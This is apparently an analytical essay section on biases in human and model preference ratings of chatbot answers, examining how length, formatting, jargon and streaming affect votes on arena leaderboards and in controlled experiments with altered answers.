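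Giving raters a list of errors to look for seems to help. Hosking and colleagues had the people who marked errors also give an overall score, and those scores matched the errors more closely than the scores of people who never saw the list. They concluded that the list had changed what raters paid attention to. But part of the difference may arise because they compared each rater's score with that rater's own error marks, and someone who dislikes an answer may be harsher on both.

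Whether audits help depends on what they measure. The 46 graduates who graded documents for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) earned $35 an hour and could be removed for failing attention checks or for disagreeing too often with other annotators. Attention checks should reduce careless votes, but a test of agreement could discourage raters from checking whether answers are correct. If seven in ten raters choose a long answer that is wrong, a rater who looks up the law will agree with only three in ten of them, while one who goes by length will agree with seven. A right to appeal against bad reviews, like the one given to annotators who worked on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) through the company Translated, might reduce the pressure to agree.

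In some audits, OpenAI checks whether contractors used AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several had lost their jobs for it. Auditors watch for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Such an audit might make raters slow down, but it doesn't test whether they chose the right answer. When a rater lets a chatbot choose, experiments on human readers no longer apply, because language models have their own biases about length and formatting.

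Raters who make little effort don't always rely on cues. The same IBTimes article quotes an anonymous contractor for several firms who sometimes chose at random or deliberately chose the worst output. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though they had been screened and offered a bonus for passing. By contrast, Hosking and colleagues' raters marked down the misplaced answers over 97% of the time. If a quarter of votes are random, the measured effects of accuracy and length both shrink by a quarter. Raters who choose the worst answer on purpose could even make length look like a disadvantage.

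For paid raters, the earlier experiments are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size. Volunteers on public ranking sites, who aren't trained, paid or audited, are probably more like the participants in those experiments. But they often ask questions that matter to them, which may give them more reason to read carefully.

### Predictions for five changes to an answer

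Suppose a researcher changes one of two equally good answers, and raters can't check the claims. The table shows how the changed answer's rating should move if people judge it only by ease of reading, by the number of arguments, by apparent effort or by averaging its parts. It marks a conflict where two of these explanations predict opposite changes.

| Change | Fluency | Argument counting | Effort | Averaging | Conflict | Observation that would decide |
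|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Up if it restates claims plainly, down if it makes reading harder | No change, unless filler looks like new points | Up | Down for a good answer, up for a poor one | Effort and averaging, for good answers | Whether the same padding helps good and poor answers equally |
| Added weak points | No change if they are as easy to read | Up | Up | Down for a good answer | Averaging against counting and effort | Whether a good answer gains or loses when total length stays the same |
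| Formatting | Up if the text becomes easier to follow | Up if bullets split one argument into several | Up if the layout looks like work | No change, unless bold type draws attention to better or worse points | Usually none | Whether eight bullets beat four with the same words, once raters know that software adds the layout |
| Simpler wording | Up | No change | Down if complex wording looks like more work | No change | Fluency and effort | Which version wins when claims and length are the same |
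| Visible generation | Up at a comfortable reading pace | No change | Up | No change | None, unless words appear too slowly | Whether the advantage disappears once raters know that software sets the pace |

More than one of these processes can operate at once, and they can offset each other, so finding no effect doesn't rule any of them out. Suppose a rater averages an answer's content with neutral filler, scoring the filler 5 out of 10 and giving it a fifth of the total weight. An answer rated 8 then falls to 7.4, and one rated 3 rises to 3.4. If apparent effort adds half a point to each, they end at 7.9 and 3.9. The good answer's score has barely changed, but the gap between the two has narrowed from 5 points to 4, which researchers would miss if they padded only good answers.

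Adding weak points to an answer makes it longer, and raters could take the extra length as a sign of more work, so both versions have to be the same length. One might make three strong points in 300 words, and the other might make the same three more briefly and add five weak ones. If raters prefer the second version, they are probably counting points. If they prefer the first, they are more likely averaging the points' strength, provided that the strong points are equally clear in both.

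Hosking and colleagues found that complex answers got slightly higher quality scores than simple ones. This doesn't clearly count against fluency, because their instructions changed more than the wording. The model wrote the simple answers as if to a child and the complex ones as if it were an expert, and the researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex ones. Oppenheimer varied the wording of existing texts and found that readers preferred the simpler versions. Neither result shows how annotators would rate two pension answers that make the same claims, one in plain language and the other in technical language.

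Researchers would learn more from each test if they ran it twice, once with questions whose answers raters can check and once with questions whose answers they can't. If Premise 2 is right, padding should win far fewer votes on a question about the capital of France than on one about pension tax. If padding helps just as much with both, it can't be helping because raters are unable to check the answers.

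## What votes on chatbot answers show about length and formatting

Public ranking sites have collected hundreds of thousands of votes on pairs of chatbot answers that differ in length and formatting. These votes show which kinds of answer tend to win but not why, because the two answers usually differ in content too. Experiments with altered answers can help explain the pattern, but they cover far fewer pairs.

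### Adding style to the ranking model

Most sites turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, $\beta$. The larger the gap between two strengths, the more often the stronger chatbot should win. To control for style, researchers add terms for the visible differences between the two answers:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f$$

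Here $P$ is the probability that chatbot A's answer wins, and $z_f$ is how much more of feature $f$ that answer has than its rival, in standard deviations. The fitted $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. If length has a positive $\gamma$, it accounts for some of a wordy chatbot's wins in the model, which lowers that chatbot's estimated strength.

Researchers usually report $\gamma$ as a percentage change in the odds, $P/(1-P)$, which makes the effect sound larger than the change in $P$ does. In an even match the odds are 1. Raising them by 8.3% gives a probability of 1.083/2.083, or about 52%, and raising them by 44.6% gives about 59%. The same increase in the odds changes $P$ less in a lopsided match. A chatbot that wins 90% of the time has odds of 9, and raising them by 8.3% increases its chance of winning only to 90.7%.

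The ranking sites' version of this method dates from August 2024, when LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied it to Chatbot Arena, the best-known of them. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists. It divided each difference by the two answers' total, so that 20 tokens against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.)

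Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, which corresponds to winning about 56% of votes in an otherwise even match. The three formatting coefficients ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

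In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena and now Arena, extended the method to emoji and tone. Answers with a very positive tone had beaten neutral ones in 64% of votes. Accounting for emoji and tone lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had customised that version "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement by the site that Willison (2025) quotes.

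Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more terms in May 2026, after the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. They adjust for the advantage that those votes gave to the answer on the left and to chatbots from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Adjusting for position is uncontroversial, because it has nothing to do with an answer's quality. It is harder to justify removing the effects of length and formatting, since either can make an answer better.

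Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw rates also reflect differences between the chatbots. In a statistical model that included style, longer answers, more formatting and slower loading were all associated with winning. The streaming study on the French site compar:IA, however, found no benefit from slower delivery.

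Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of thought. Controlling for loading time lowered the reasoning versions of Claude in its ranking. But reasoning before answering makes a chatbot slower, and these versions did better than the ordinary ones on difficult questions, so the control may have removed some of the credit for better answers.

### Formatting in 137,293 French votes

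The most detailed analysis of style in votes, by Zilinskas and colleagues, uses 137,293 votes in French from compar:IA, excluding ties. It measures only the text on the screen when the user voted. The main formatting analysis covers 116 chatbots. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with each extra standard deviation of a formatting feature when the statistical model included that feature alone, all five features, or all five plus length and language.

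| Feature | By itself | With other formatting | With length and language too | Chance of winning from an even match (last model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% | 50.6% |

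The estimates shrink from left to right because these features tend to occur together, so the estimate from a model with only one feature also reflects the others. In the last column, bold text is associated with winning among answers that are similar on everything else the researchers measured, but this does not isolate the effect of bold text itself.

Much of the raw pattern arises because chatbots that win often also tend to use more formatting. The estimate for bold would be +29.1% instead of +11.0% without controlling for the chatbots' strengths.

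Some results suggest that users reward formatting where it is useful. Code blocks were associated with winning when the prompt asked for code (+13.1%) and with losing when it asked for a piece of writing (−6.1%). Bold text had a positive estimate in eight of nine kinds of task, all except translation, where there is little reason to emphasise anything. These comparisons are rough because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts by keywords and couldn't place about a third of them.

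The estimates also varied by subject. The estimate for bold was +43.9% in law and +16.9% in business, economics and finance, and the annotator's question about pension tax could belong to either subject. But the estimates for smaller subject groups are imprecise, and the researchers warn against reading much into the order of the subjects.

### Length, vocabulary and readability

In the full model, an extra standard deviation of length raised an answer's odds of winning by 8.3% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 10.6), a modest gain from 50% of votes to about 52%. Chen and colleagues found a much larger advantage on the same site, 13.9 points for an answer 2.7 times as long as its rival. However, the two figures use different units, and the 8.3% excludes any effect that length shares with formatting and language.

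Much of the association between length and winning is counted under one of the language measures, the type-token ratio. This is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, and it falls as a text grows because words like "the" keep recurring. In the full model, a ratio one standard deviation higher lowered the odds of winning by 26.3%, so a lower ratio raised them. If one answer is a standard deviation longer than the other and its ratio is therefore a standard deviation lower, its odds are multiplied by 1.083/0.737, a 47% increase, which means winning about 59.5% of votes. Long answers won't usually differ by exactly that much on both measures, but 8.3% clearly understates how strongly length goes with winning.

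Extra length helped shorter answers more. A standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among answers of below-median length, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. This is consistent with users correctly treating shortness as a sign of incompleteness. But bias could also produce this pattern, because a biased user could be more impressed by the difference between 60 and 160 words than by the difference between 900 and 1,000.

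Vocabulary variety was more strongly and consistently associated with winning votes than length was. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the average share of distinct words in a 50-token window moved through each answer, which avoids penalising long texts. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, equivalent to going from 50% to about 54% of votes. The association remained positive with another measure of variety (+12.7%), and when common function words (+11.7%) or capitalised words (+13.3%) were excluded.

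Unlike length and bold type, vocabulary variety isn't visible at a glance. Readers may dislike repetitive prose. Varied wording may also come from specific content, since an answer that names the relevant treaty, tax form and deadline uses more different words than one that keeps repeating "it depends on the rules". A vote for the more varied answer would then partly be a vote for its substance. A 50-token window also misses some repetition, such as a conclusion restated three paragraphs later.

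Readability hardly mattered. Neither the score from a French readability formula (−0.8%) nor mean sentence length had a statistically significant effect. Answers with a larger share of long sentences did slightly worse (−3.6%). These results give the fluency account little support, but readability formulas only roughly measure how easy a text feels to a particular reader.

### One question or several

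About 11% of the votes came after a user had put more than one question to both chatbots. These users had seen how each chatbot follows instructions and responds to corrections, so formatting might matter less to them. In the full model, bold raised the odds of winning by 15.8% in votes on a single answer and by only 3.1% in votes on longer conversations. Headers raised the odds by 8.6% and 3.5%. The effects of length (10.9% and 7.7%) and vocabulary variety (16.2% and 13.7%) differed less, and neither difference was significant.

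This fits the ELM's claim that cues matter less when people have more information and a reason to use it, though the theory doesn't obviously explain why this would apply to bold text but not to length. Zilinskas and colleagues prefer the explanation that bold type and headers help people find what matters in an answer, which becomes less useful once they know more about the chatbots. They also point out that users decide whether to continue. Those who do may be more interested in the subject or have asked a different kind of question.

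How the study counts formatting may explain part of the drop. It totals the formatting across all the answers in a conversation, so ten extra pieces of bold text count the same in a single answer as they do spread over five, where they are much less noticeable. But it counts words the same way, and the estimate for length fell by only about a third.

### Whether adjusted rankings are more accurate

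Style control moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places in the full analysis. compar:IA's own leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting, which in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but that is not independent evidence for it, because their expectations come from reputation and other rankings.

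A better check is to compare the rankings with scores from tests that don't depend on votes. If the advantage of long, formatted answers were mostly bias, removing it should bring the ranking closer to the chatbots' test results. The table gives the rank correlation between each ranking and each test.

| Test | Chatbots compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
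|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
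| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven tests, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. But the changes are small compared with their uncertainty. For the Epoch index, the formatting adjustment changed the correlation by −0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.079 to +0.054. The drop across all seven tests is weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were independent, because they involve many of the same chatbots and partly measure the same abilities.

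Several things could explain why the adjusted rankings did no better. Capable chatbots may format their answers more and explain more, in which case the adjustment takes away credit they deserve. The tests may also measure the wrong thing, because someone who asks for a recipe or a cover letter doesn't need a chatbot that can solve research mathematics. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the live leaderboard, were also missing from the comparison with the Epoch index.

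The underlying problem is that $\gamma$ combines bias with credit for quality. The chatbots' strengths account for their average quality but not for the quality of each answer. Suppose that a vote depends on quality with weight $b_q$ and on length itself with weight $b_c$, and that among answers by the same two chatbots, each standard deviation of extra length goes with an increase of $\rho$ in quality. The fitted coefficient is then roughly

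$$\gamma = b_c + b_q\,\rho$$

An 8.3% increase in the odds corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.08. If longer answers are no better ($\rho = 0$), then $b_c$ is 0.08 and the whole association is bias. If $b_q = 1$ and $\rho = 0.08$, then $b_c$ is 0 and none of the association is bias. Both cases would produce the same votes, so collecting more votes wouldn't tell us which is true.

The benchmark results therefore don't justify calling the whole advantage of long, formatted answers a bias, but they don't rule out bias either. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which is sensible as long as readers don't assume that the adjusted ranking reflects substance alone.

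### The same answer, lengthened

Altered pairs avoid this problem by keeping the content roughly the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found a strong preference for structured answers, tested length and jargon in the same way. For length, GPT-4o lengthened an answer and then shortened the longer version, and people compared the two. The table shows how often people and reward models chose the altered answer.

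| Change | People (majority of three) | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| More structured | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| More jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People usually preferred the shorter version. Only 89 pairs had a clear winner, but the 95% confidence interval for how often the longer version won, about 24% to 44%, is still below half. But the preference was milder than it looks, because all three raters agreed on only about one in six of these pairs. If they agreed equally often whichever version won, roughly 43% of individual votes went to the longer answer.

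Differences in setup may explain why this result seems to conflict with both the arena votes and the NeurIPS trial. Longer answers in the arena may contain more information, whereas the long and short versions here were supposed to contain the same information. These raters could compare the two versions, which the NeurIPS evaluators could not. They also had to justify every choice in writing, which may have made them read more carefully than visitors to a ranking site.

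The lengthened answers may also have been harder to read. In the paper's example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes one of over 40 words, with phrases like "cardiovascular system functionality". It also gains some detail, such as a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day. Raters who disliked the longer version may have objected to its prose more than its length, and padding in short, plain sentences might have been rated higher.

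The jargon results show how misleading an association can be. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. When the researchers added the jargon, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary pairs, answers with technical terms probably also have better or more expert content, and people may choose them for that content despite the jargon. Longer answers could likewise win more often in arena votes even if people dislike the extra length itself.

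### People and language models

Language models have often favoured length more than people do. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared the choices of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with human votes on pairs of conversations. People tended to choose the longer conversation, and the models did so more strongly. GPT-4 disagreed with people 33 percentage points more often when people had chosen the shorter conversation than when they had chosen the longer one, and the gap for GPT-3.5 was 43 points.

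The gap overstates how much more the models favoured length than people did. Suppose the longer conversation is better in 70% of pairs, and a person and a model each pick the better one 80% of the time, independently. Both then choose the longer conversation equally often. Yet the model disagrees with 42% of the person's choices when the person picks the shorter conversation and only 26% when the person picks the longer one, a gap of 16 points. This is because the person is wrong more often when picking the shorter conversation. The models Saito and colleagues used are also now three years old.

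Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 compare ordinary answers with altered ones. Detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, but an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original. Hu and colleagues conclude that length helps mainly because it adds information. Such repetition is very obvious padding, though, and subtler padding might have succeeded.

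A reward model can choose the longer answer as often as people do and still choose it in the wrong cases, so correcting the rate isn't enough. After retraining, Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models chose the longer answer about 15 percentage points less often, which brought their rate closer to people's. But the share of pairs on which they disagreed with people fell by only 3.4 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0).

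### The predictions checked

The table compares the predictions about changes to an answer, and about raters who can't check one, with these results.

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers win more votes | They do on all three ranking sites, but they may also be better | Supported |
| Padding raises a rating because it looks like effort | People usually preferred the shorter of two versions of an answer | Contradicted when raters see both versions |
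| Padding hurts good answers and helps poor ones (averaging) | Nobody padded good and poor answers separately | Untested |
| Added weak points raise a rating at the same total length (counting) | Nobody varied the number of points alone | Untested |
| Formatting raises a rating | Bold and headers go with winning, and people preferred structured versions | Supported |
| Eight bullets beat four with the same words (counting) | Lists hardly matter in the full French model, but the words also differed | Untested |
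| Simpler wording raises a rating (fluency) | Plain versions beat jargon, but readability formulas barely predict votes | Supported in altered pairs only |
| Complex wording raises a rating because it looks like more work | People usually rejected the version with jargon | Contradicted |
| Visible generation raises a rating | The same answers won more often on compar:IA when they streamed | Supported |
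| Cues matter more when raters can't check the substance | Bold matters less in longer conversations, but users chose whether to continue | Untested |

The two verdicts on wording come from the same experiment, which tested whether people prefer fluent wording or wording that suggests effort. The plain and technical versions were supposed to have roughly the same length and content, and people clearly preferred the plain one. However, the questions were single sentences from ordinary users, and the rewriting instructions asked for language that would suit "a technically proficient audience", so a rater could reasonably reject the technical version as unsuitable for the person who asked. Tax lawyers comparing two answers about pensions might prefer the technical terms.
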